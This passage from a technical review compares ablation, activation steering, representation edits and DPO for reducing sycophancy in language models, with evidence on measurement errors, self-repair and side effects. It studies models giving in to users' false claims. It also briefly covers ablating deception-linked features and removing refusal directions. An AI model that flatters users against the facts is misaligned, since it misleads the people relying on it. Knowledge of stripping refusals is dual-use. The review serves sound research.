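2. So the model needs these rows for the behaviour.
3. So these rows implement the behaviour.

The step from 1 to 2 fails if the code deleted something other than the intended rows, or if deleting any similar set of rows would have had the same effect. The step from 2 to 3 is weaker still, because a behaviour needs many components that don't implement it. For example, deleting the components that process a user's objection would stop the model from giving in to it, but the model also needs those components to accept a valid correction.

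### Deleting the wrong thing

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a coding error in an ablation meant to silence one attention head at a time. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention module's output, after the matrix W_O had already mixed all the heads together. In GPT-2 small, this amounts to deleting 64 rows of W_O instead of the 64 columns that belong to the head.

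Suppose two heads produce the numbers 1 and 2, and W_O has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The module's output is (3, 2). Silencing the first head gives (2, 2), but zeroing the first output coordinate gives (0, 2), which removes contributions from both heads.

Huang compared the faulty and corrected versions on a task in which GPT-2 small had to repeat a sequence of four words. The effects of silencing each of the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated between the two versions (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The error would not have been obvious from the faulty ranking alone, but a simple test catches it by checking that the intervention changes only the chosen head's part of the input to W_O.

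The choice of measure can also hide an effect. In the same study, GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly, so no deletion could lower its accuracy. A researcher who used arithmetic accuracy as the second behaviour would conclude that every deletion left arithmetic intact. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall even when accuracy is zero.

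One of Pandey's checks has this weakness. Silencing the chosen heads left Qwen3-8B's accuracy on true-or-false statements at 50%, which is about what guessing would give. The check is more informative for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B, which both started near 69% and changed by only about a point.

### Choosing the right random components

Huang chose five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Silencing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. The chosen heads therefore matter much more for copying than typical heads do.

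It is less clear that the five heads matter specifically for copying. Silencing them lowered the log-probability for copying by 0.139 more than for arithmetic, and 7.8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large. In a rerun with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets matched or exceeded it. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so they may do general processing that many tasks rely on.

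Random components should also match the chosen ones in norm, since a head with large output weights can disturb the model more, regardless of its function. Pandey silenced the heads that rank highly for both sycophancy and judging statements, then silenced random heads for comparison. The numbers are the change in the gap between the model's scores for agreeing and disagreeing with a false claim, and a positive number means a shift towards agreement.

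| Model | Chosen heads | Random, same norm | Random, same number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

In Mistral, random heads with the same norm had more than two thirds of the effect of the chosen heads. Using random heads matched only in number would have made the chosen heads look about 45 times as important. In Gemma and Llama, the chosen heads have a clearly larger effect than random heads under either comparison.

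The direction of the effect also varies between models. Silencing the chosen heads made Gemma agree with false claims more often, but lowered Qwen3-8B's sycophancy rate by 61 points. Qwen's rate could only fall because it initially agreed with every false claim, but silencing random heads with the same norm barely changed its scores, so this ceiling can't fully explain the drop. Heads found by the same procedure seem to reduce agreement in one model and increase it in another, so it is hard to assign them a single role.

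### When later layers compensate

Deleting a component can also leave a behaviour unchanged even though the component normally contributes to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

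They measured a module's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the module's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the module's output and let the rest of the model respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing the output can also disrupt later layers.

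This was partly because a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less after the deletion. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Self-repair this large can reverse the ranking of components by importance. If one layer adds 10 to the score and later layers restore 70% of the loss when it is deleted, the deletion lowers the score by only 3. Deleting another layer that adds 4 but has no backup lowers the score by 4, so an ablation study would rank the second layer as more important. A deletion that has little effect is poor evidence that the component does nothing in the intact model.

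McGrath and colleagues removed whole modules, so the 70% figure may not apply to small sets of rows. They note, however, that earlier work found backup heads in GPT-2 small. The Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which had been the usual explanation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy.

Replacing the outputs of 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages changed sycophancy by only 3.5 points (95% interval −10 to +17), but removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised it by 10.5 points. Copying the heads' activations from prompts with a correct opinion into runs with a wrong one closed 13.1% of the gap between the two, compared with 0.7% for random heads. Pandey concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary at this scale, and attributes this to redundancy.

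Redundancy is a reasonable explanation for Llama-3.1-70B, but it fits Llama-3.3-70B less well, where the same necessity test gave −20.1%, compared with −3.4% for random heads. If other components had taken over, the result should have been close to zero.

A different test of sufficiency removes every attention head, then restores a few. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two of the 208 heads returned the sycophancy rate to the full model's 32%. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, restoring one of 1,600 heads produced a rate of 41%, compared with only 1% in the full model. A model with one working attention head can barely process its prompt, so the 41% may only reflect a bias towards one answer. Copying activations into an otherwise intact model gives better evidence.

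### Neurons with several functions

Even a correct deletion with good controls can mislead if the deleted neuron has several unrelated functions. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because they believed most neurons do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) weakened that belief. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using MLP neurons as using sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace the circuits behind particular outputs.

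In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that apparent mixtures of concepts often have a common theme. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes, though researchers had long taken it as a sign of arbitrary mixing.

The essay estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, according to the extracts in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons, though thezvi cautions that the two figures don't measure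 the same thing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that neurons may have different effects in combination, so understanding each one separately wouldn't give a complete picture.

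These findings make row ablation look more promising, but they don't justify concluding that a neuron implements a behaviour because it is necessary for it. Zeroing a neuron's gate row removes both of its poles, which may have different functions. Anthropic's result concerns a neuron's contribution at one time, whereas deleting a row affects every prompt.

A neuron with one meaning can serve several behaviours. The neurons that Liu and colleagues deleted from Qwen3.5-2B may be an example. If their only function is to make the model doubt the preceding statement, they contribute both to correcting users and to giving in to them. Calling them "sycophancy neurons" would then be wrong, even if they are perfectly interpretable.

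### Two kinds of sycophancy head

Two studies from 2026 found opposite effects from silencing small sets of heads. Pandey made Gemma-2-2B much more sycophantic, while Chen and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B much less so. Differences between the models may play a part, but the researchers also looked for different things.

Pandey compared prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion with prompts in which the user states a correct one. Both contain an opinion, so this comparison finds heads that respond to whether the opinion is true. Chen and colleagues compared prompts that contain a wrong opinion with prompts that contain none, which finds heads that carry the opinion itself. They also think Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness.

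For their main tests, Chen and colleagues selected questions that the model answers correctly without a user's suggestion but gets wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer, so the initial sycophancy rate was 100%. They used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another. Copying the outputs of four early attention heads from runs without the suggestion lowered Llama's rate to 13.5%. Patching ten heads lowered the rate to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B, and patching twenty lowered Gemma's to 13.1%. The effect of the suggestion is therefore spread across more heads in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama.

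They also set single heads to zero. In Llama, this raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on the plain questions by at most 6. The largest gains in Mistral and Gemma were 16.0 and 17.8 points. The heads with the largest effects under patching were not always the best ones to set to zero.

This is because patching removes only the part of a head's output that changes when the user states an opinion, while ablation removes all of it. Suppose two heads add the following amounts to the correct answer's lead over the wrong one.

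| | Head A | Head B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution without the opinion | 2.0 | 0 |
| Contribution with the opinion | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Change from patching, opinion present | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Change from ablation, opinion present | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Change from ablation, no opinion | −2.0 | 0 |

Patching ranks head A first because the opinion changes its output more. But head A also helps the model find the correct answer, so deleting it does harm whether or not the opinion is present, and head B is the better one to delete. Patching scores are therefore better evidence of which heads carry the opinion than of which ones a developer could remove, for which ablation scores are better.

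Chen and colleagues ranked heads for deletion by the model's accuracy after deleting each one, and they don't report deleting random heads for comparison. Their patching results are better supported because they hold across several kinds of prompt. Eight of the top ten heads were the same for open-ended trivia, an opinion stated after the model's first answer, and an opinion that describes the wrong answer without naming it.

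Chen and colleagues also tested whether heads store the suggested answer. They copied a head's output from one trivia question into the run for an unrelated question, then checked whether the first question's suggested answer became more likely. The late heads that retrieve answers raised its probability substantially, and the opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect. The opinion heads seem to carry a reference to whatever the user suggested, which later layers look up in the prompt. They can therefore cause a sycophantic answer without storing it.

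Instruction tuning appears to have strengthened these heads rather than created them. Seven of the top ten opinion heads were already in the top ten in Llama's base model. Instruction tuning more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means that patching fully restores the original answer, but it barely changed the heads that retrieve answers.

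In both studies, ablating the chosen heads changed deference to the user a great deal and factual accuracy much less, which suggests that ablation did more than damage the model. But accuracy on plain questions is a limited test of selectivity. Chen and colleagues used only wrong user opinions, so their deletions may also have stopped the model from accepting correct ones. If so, the heads are responsible for listening to the user in general more than for sycophancy.

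Pandey also found a limit to attributing behaviour to whole heads. When users express opinions with no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads respond, but they write in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one they use when there is a factual answer. Silencing these heads had small effects that differed in sign between models. Deleting a head removes everything it writes, whereas a representation edit could in principle remove one direction and keep the other.

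### The best place to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing results barely predict how well editing a fact at a given layer will work. Causal tracing corrupts a prompt, then restores activations in one part of the model at a time to see which ones recover the correct fact. The researchers used it to look for where the model stores facts, then edited facts at different layers.

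A simple explanation is that the residual stream adds up contributions from many layers to produce the final score for an answer, so a large enough change to one layer's contribution can override a fact stored in another layer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Evidence about where a fact is stored is also a poor guide to which layer to edit.

Where an edit is made may matter more for erasing a fact than for replacing it. For example, Suslik and colleagues edited a concept's own embeddings, which made the concept much harder to relearn. An edit that only overrides a fact may leave enough information for the model to recover it.

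Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, question whether a capability has a single location at all. They argue that it occupies a few directions in the weights of many components, and that each component serves many capabilities. To test this, they trained a small change to every attention and MLP matrix of Llama-3.2-1B, in the form

ΔW = (α/r)BA

where B has r columns and A has r rows, so that ΔW has rank at most r. They used r = 2. The training made correct and incorrect answers to the target task equally likely, while penalties kept the change small and limited its effect on ordinary text.

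The SCALPEL paper compares its method with eight others that identify important components and then add noise to them. Every method could change only ten components. On a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence, SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points, while perplexity rose only from 11.1 to 11.2 and the average score on 24 other tasks fell only from 0.50 to 0.49. Adding noise to the components that causal tracing picked lowered accuracy by 38 points, but raised perplexity to 104 and cut the other tasks' average score to 0.04. On the remaining four tasks, SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 20 to 28 points, again with little damage.

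These results show that a small distributed edit can disable an ability selectively. They are weaker evidence about where the ability resides, because SCALPEL trained its edit to spare other abilities, while the noise was not trained at all. Some gaps are also tiny. Each test set had only 20 to 40 questions, so the two-point lead over the next best method on translation is about one question.

The low rank was also a design choice. The edit lowered moral reasoning by 28 points and common-sense reasoning by 21 with r = 2, but by 44 and 3 points with r = 1, so the experiments don't show that each capability uses a fixed number of directions. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the two-dimensional edit needn't be unique or minimal. An edit that makes two answers equally likely could also interfere with the final choice while leaving the ability itself intact.

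Retraining can test whether a deleted behaviour comes back. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried this on DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million parameters. Each cycle deleted up to 50 sparse autoencoder features linked to false statements, then fine-tuned the model on false statements for several epochs. The deception score dropped after every deletion and recovered during the fine-tuning. After ten cycles, perplexity had risen from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed across the model and entangled with its general language ability.

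The experiment gives little support for that conclusion. Training on false statements would probably teach a model to produce them even if the deletion had removed everything it previously used to do so. The score also measures how strongly certain features respond to false statements, and doesn't directly measure what the model writes. Most of the rise in perplexity came during fine-tuning, so training on a narrow set of texts could account for much of it. Kapelko suggests deleting random features as a control. Fine-tuning a copy without deleting anything would be at least as useful, because it would show how much of the damage comes from the training alone.

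## Side effects on fluency and usefulness

How much an edit harms a model's fluency and usefulness depends on the edit's strength. A steering vector with a tiny α does no harm but doesn't change the behaviour either, while a huge α makes the model produce gibberish. Comparing the damage done by different methods is therefore of little use without also measuring how much each one changed the behaviour.

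### Comparing methods at the same effect

The next table uses invented numbers for a model that changes half of its correct answers under pushback, a flip rate of 50%. It shows each method at its default setting and at a setting that lowers the flip rate to 20%.

| Invented example | Flip rate | Perplexity | Benchmark accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 50% | 10.0 | 65% |
| Row ablation, default | 40% | 10.2 | 64% |
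| Steering, default | 10% | 12.0 | 57% |
| Row ablation, matched | 20% | 12.6 | 55% |
| Steering, matched | 20% | 10.5 | 63% |

When both methods reached a flip rate of 20%, row ablation lowered accuracy by ten points and steering by only two. At the default settings, ablation lowered accuracy by one point and steering by eight, but the default ablation barely changed the behaviour.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a plain description of a behaviour into a set of sparse autoencoder features to steer. They compared it with putting the description in the prompt, using 14 behaviours such as humour and empathy and 171 MMLU questions. Llama-3.3-70B answered 73.4% of the questions correctly with Auto Steer and 86.9% with the prompt. The prompt did not reduce accuracy, but it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02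 points on a five-point scale, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.48. Sprejer and colleagues tried only one steering strength, so a weaker setting might have matched the prompt's small effect with little loss of accuracy.

Two methods can sometimes be ranked without matching them for behaviour strength, because one does better on both behaviour and accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, combining Auto Steer with the prompt gave more of the requested behaviour than Auto Steer alone (3.86 against 3.34) and higher accuracy (52.9% against 46.3%).

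A fair comparison requires running each method at many strengths, then comparing perplexity, judged fluency, benchmark accuracy and other behaviours at settings that change the target behaviour by the same amount. This should be repeated for several amounts of change, because a method can have milder side effects than another when the change is small but worse ones when it is large.

Some studies instead fix the allowed damage and compare the effects, so their results depend on the limit chosen. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counts only steering strengths at which a judge rates both fluency and adherence to the prompt above 85 out of 100. In a test of emotional writing, raising this threshold from 75 to 90 reduced the effect of contrastive activation addition by 94 percentage points and that of the paper's own method by 64. The effect of a third method,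 SEA, did not fall, but only because it was so weak that the text already met the stricter limit.

### What perplexity misses

In these studies, perplexity can mean either the steered model's perplexity on existing text or the unsteered model's perplexity on text the steered model wrote. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges during training, reports both.

Perplexity can miss repetition. On existing text, the model never has to continue its own output, so a tendency to loop may not show. On generated text, a loop can even improve the score. Suppose a model writes a sentence in which each token has a probability of 0.1, then repeats it nine times with a probability of 0.9 per token. The perplexity of the first sentence is 10, but the perplexity of the whole passage is about 1.4.

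Very low perplexity is suspicious because it can come from repetitive text. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) compared steering methods only at settings where perplexity was between 0.01 and 1.5 times the unsteered level. The upper limit excludes text that is improbable under the scoring model, but the lower limit excludes almost nothing. On Llama-3.1-8B, one method qualified with perplexity at 0.37 times the unsteered level, which could reflect clear, simple writing or heavy repetition.

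Their comparison still shows that sycophancy is hard to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, only one of nine methods, CircuitSteer, had a setting that reduced sycophancy by at least 0.02 and stayed within the limits. CircuitSteer, which steers matching features in several layers, achieved a reduction of just 0.057. In Llama, inference-time intervention reduced sycophancy by 0.356, compared with 0.156 for CircuitSteer, and had lower perplexity.

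Repetition counts and fluency ratings can catch repetitive loops that perplexity misses. Benchmark accuracy can also mislead, because an edit can change a multiple-choice score without changing what the model would write. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, steering towards sycophancy seemed to reduce it in a two-option test because the vector was pushing the model towards one of the answer letters. The reversal disappeared in two of three models when the steering acted only on the assistant's turn.

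Fluency and accuracy scores don't show whether an edit has changed other behaviours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that AxBench scores fluency and instruction following but doesn't explicitly test whether steering changed concepts it should have left alone.

### No direct comparison of all four

No published study seems to have run row ablation, activation steering, a representation edit and DPO on the same model at matched effects, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover part of this comparison. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these on sycophancy, applied DPO, supervised fine-tuning and steering to the same four models.

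| Study | Methods compared | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues | Editing single weights, steering, prompting | Honesty, sexism |
| Perin and colleagues | Steering, two representation edits, task vectors from fine-tuning | Sycophancy and other traits |
| Uppaal and colleagues | Representation edit, DPO | Toxicity |
| Sun and colleagues | Steering, representation edit, full and low-rank fine-tuning | Refusal, truthfulness, short reasoning |
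| Ma and colleagues | Steering, DPO, supervised fine-tuning | Sycophancy |
| Yang and colleagues (October 2026) | 23 methods, including steering, prompting, full and low-rank fine-tuning | Inserting topics |

Results from different studies are hard to combine. If a representation edit beats DPO on toxicity in one study and steering beats DPO on sycophancy in another, we still can't tell whether the edit or steering is better. The reported side effects also vary widely, from a slight rise in perplexity with ProFS to the loss of nearly a third of one model's utility with Steer2Edit.

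Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on the small datasets they had used to build their steering vectors. When the goal was to shorten reasoning, full fine-tuning gave about the same balance between length and accuracy as steering, and rank-one fine-tuning had little effect. In the October 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, increasing a method's strength generally increased both its effect and its side effects. On non-English prompts, steering often worked as well as it did in English, but the replies lost more relevance and fluency.

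### Deletion can fail suddenly

The number of deleted weights is a poor predictor of the damage. In OLMo-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, one researcher zeroed a single weight in W_d, which connects neuron 1710 in the second layer to coordinate 1764 of the residual stream. Perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2884.3. Given a prompt that ended "Tokyo is in", the model continued with "the ocean" and then repeated itself.

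The researcher then froze the model and trained a vector to add to row 1764, using 400 short training steps on a laptop. Perplexity fell to 25.2, reversing about 93% of the rise in average log-loss. The trained vector pointed in a quite different direction from the original row (cosine similarity 0.13), so the training didn't simply restore that row.

Deleting either that row or that neuron would remove the same weight. Plain Wanda could easily select the neuron if it is very active on all text. Whichever score is used to choose a deletion, it is worth checking the choice against published lists of such "super weights" and measuring perplexity before going further.

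*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* tested damage more broadly, with 2,528 lesions across five models of about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer, and the lesions covered all seven types of attention and MLP matrix. Another language model then checked the edited models' replies to 20 prompts for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage.

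Lesions in the MLP produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of replies, and lesions in attention did so in 56.8%. The kinds of symptom differed more than the rates:

- MLP lesions tended to make replies vague, formulaic or irrelevant. Deleting gate weights often left only punctuation or repeated small words.
- Attention lesions more often caused false starts and malformed words. In one example, after damage to a key matrix, the model wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

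Loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' replies. This figure overstates the effect of deletion because it includes some replies from undamaged models. The models also always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops.

The effects also depended on the lesion's location and the model's size. Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the layers caused almost no symptoms. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damaging any single layer had no detectable effect, but deleting a quarter of the gate weights in several layers at once produced loops in 41% of replies. Doing the same to the key weights produced loops in only 2%.

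These lesions are far larger than a targeted row ablation. Liu and colleagues deleted 20 of 147,000 neurons, whereas the smallest of these lesions removes a random quarter of a matrix. The lesions show what kinds of failure to look for after a deletion, but they are of little help in estimating how often a small, well-chosen deletion would fail.

### Steering gets worse as it gets stronger

Steering usually fails more gradually. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge an argument by its logical form instead of its content. The best steering strengths were about 0.4 to 0.6, where perplexity rose by no more than 5%. At 0.8 and above, it rose by more than 10%. A method like this can do harm even when perplexity stays acceptable. In a broad exam-style test, accuracy fell more on factual subjects than on reasoning.

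Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a sweep of this kind to choose steering strengths for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and each direction of steering, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 points. The vector then had to stay within the same limits and still change the behaviour on new questions, with no further tuning.

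| Budget | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

With the one-point budget, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. Some of these failures are probably noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a vector changes the outcome on 8% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy then runs from about −1.4 to +1.4 points. Because Raj required the lower end of the interval to stay within the budget, the vector would fail even though it did no net harm.

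Skills outside the three benchmarks were not protected in the same way. At the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so 14 of the 56 individual drops were clearly larger than chance, but the average drop is a reason not to assume that a vector is safe because MMLU is unaffected.

Written replies showed problems that the multiple-choice tests couldn't. Raj made 288 comparisons of replies to the same prompt with negative, zero and positive steering. In 12 of them, all with Llama-3.1-8B, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Steering worked in both directions for sycophancy, with average scores on a judge's 0-to-4 scale of 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, both directions raised the score from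 1.86 to about 2.08, so the vector may simply be making the model worse.

Several safeguards can reduce the damage. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, used three of them together:

1. Rescale each steered activation to its original length. If steering adds (5, 2) to the activation (3, 4), the sum is (8, 6), which has length 10. Halving it gives (4, 3), with the original length of 5 but a new direction.
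2. Cap activations that become too large.
3. Penalise tokens the model has already used.

Steering can be limited to a random share of the tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of them kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, both perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered. However, the main test kept the steering strength α fixed, so steering half the tokens also halved the average steering per token. A weaker vector on every token might have worked just as well, and would be the natural control.

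Other methods constrain the steering vector. Adding a vector δ to an attention query changes the score for a token with key k in proportion to δ·k, so a δ perpendicular to k leaves that score unchanged. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses projections of this kind and reports keeping over 95% of the steering effect with less than a 10% loss of utility. *CANS* (2026) instead calculates a separate strength for each neuron and limits how much the steering may affect general-purpose inputs.

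A more radical approach is to build steering into pretraining. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model with a separate input for control signals. They report stronger steering than prompts or activation methods achieve on comparable models, with no loss of fluency. The method requires pretraining a new model, so it can't be used to change an existing one.

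### DPO can teach the wrong lesson fluently

Models usually still write well after DPO, so their failures are easier to miss, though there are exceptions such as Llama, whose perplexity doubled in the toxicity experiments. For sycophancy, the main risk is that the model learns to ignore all objections. Ma and colleagues measured this with two kinds of follow-up message. In one, the user insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. In the other, a reference note supported the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong.

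They then trained the models on pairs that reward keeping a correct answer under pressure, either alone or mixed with pairs that reward changing a wrong answer when given evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Ideally, the model gives in to pressure less often and updates on evidence more often.

| Question set | Giving in, pressure pairs only | Updating, pressure pairs only | Giving in, mixed pairs | Updating, mixed pairs |
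| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, training on pressure pairs alone made the model much worse at using evidence, and its accuracy on the plain questions fell by 7.1 points. Mixing in the other pairs prevented nearly all of this damage. A developer who measured only the flip rate would have preferred the model trained on pressure pairs alone. On mathematics, however, the model trained on the mixed data gave in to pressure more often than before.

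DPO can also backfire when a model rarely gives in to pressure. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave in 17.1% of the time on average. DPO on pressure pairs raised that rate on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 percentage points.

Evidence on other abilities is patchier. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained code models to fill gaps in programs. On one group of tests, DPO produced 7 to 49 fewer exact matches per hundred than either supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, which combines supervised training with a preference term. DPO may have done worse because it can make even the preferred answer less likely. This compares training methods, so it doesn't show that DPO destroyed an ability the original model had.

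A loss of variety is harder to measure. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes models that settle on a default perspective and respond less to prompts that call for a different one. Its DPO runs used 438 preference pairs per pass through the data, all favouring the same side, so the training did not reward the model for keeping other views available.

*Don't Lose Focus* found that the utility of models with low-rank fine-tuning fell steadily as the training set grew.

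### Spillover between behaviours

Representation edits are especially prone to changing other behaviours, because projecting out a direction affects everything that uses it. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested this with five categories of request that models refuse, such as requests involving copyright or deception. They removed the two main directions associated with one category and measured how much the gap between the log-probabilities of refusing and complying changed in all five.

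| Model | Same category | Other categories | Random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The edits changed the other categories almost as much as the intended one. In Gemma, editing one category could strongly affect another, while editing the second had little effect on the first.

All five categories end in the same choice between refusing and complying, and the directions that Sharma and colleagues removed still included this shared part. The results are therefore good evidence that one kind of refusal is hard to edit separately from the others, but much weaker evidence about whether editing refusal would change sycophancy.

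Raj's seven behaviours are more varied, and steering one affected the others less. With a vector about a fifth as long as a typical activation, steering one behaviour changed the probability of another by 0.036 on average at the depth with the most spillover, and by 0.006 to 0.016 at other depths. The vectors that Raj selected changed the probability of their own target behaviour by 0.124 on average, though at different strengths. Spillover between distinct behaviours can still be large. For example, Perin and colleagues' edit against hallucination nearly halved Llama's sycophancy score.

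Comparing two vectors is a poor way to predict the spillover from one behaviour to another. In Raj's data, the vectors' cosine similarity correlated weakly (0.29) with the direction and size of the spillover taken together, and almost not at all (0.04) with its size alone. The only reliable check is to measure the other behaviours after the edit.

For sycophancy, the most important of these is accepting a valid correction. Ma and colleagues looked for the neurons and heads that matter most for giving in and for updating on evidence. On TruthfulQA, the two lists of 50 neurons shared 32 to 45, depending on the model. The corresponding steering directions had a cosine similarity of around 0.6.

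Some of that overlap may come from the method. Both directions measure the difference between a conversation with a follow-up message and one without, so both include whatever changes when the user sends another message, regardless of its content. A neutral follow-up such as "Thanks, go on" would be a useful control.

Ma and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy without affecting updating by removing the part of one behaviour's direction that lies along the other's. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, this leaves 80% of the original length. After the change, 10 of 36 settings improved updating under both ways of presenting the evidence without making the model give in more, up from 5. The best setting for Llama-3.1-8B lowered the rate of giving in by 9.4 points and raised updating by 4.5 points, much smaller gains than the mixed DPO data produced on the same question set.

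### Practical differences

A developer can undo any of these edits by restoring the original weights, but someone who has only the edited model can't. Later training may not undo them either. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, a weight edit that made replies shorter lasted, on average, through both 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning and about 420 steps of reinforcement learning. The amounts of data in the table are typical of the studies covered so far, and other behaviours may need more.

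| | Row ablation | Activation steering | Representation edit | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversibility | Restore the saved rows | Switch off the vector | Restore the weights or subtract the edit | Restore the original model |
| Adjustability | Coarse, by changing the number of rows | Any strength, even between replies | Fine, but each change rewrites weights | Retrain, or scale the weight change |
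| Data needed | Dozens to hundreds of matched prompts | About 70 to 900 pairs | About 50 to 500 pairs | Hundreds to tens of thousands of pairs |
| Cost to build | Forward passes | Forward passes and a strength sweep | Forward passes and matrix algebra | Gradient training |
| Cost to run | None | Tiny for a fixed vector, up to about 50% slower for some adaptive methods | None | None |
| Typical failure | Sudden collapse, loops or loss of a shared function | Falling accuracy and coherence as strength rises | Spillover into behaviours that share the direction | Fluent replies that ignore valid corrections |
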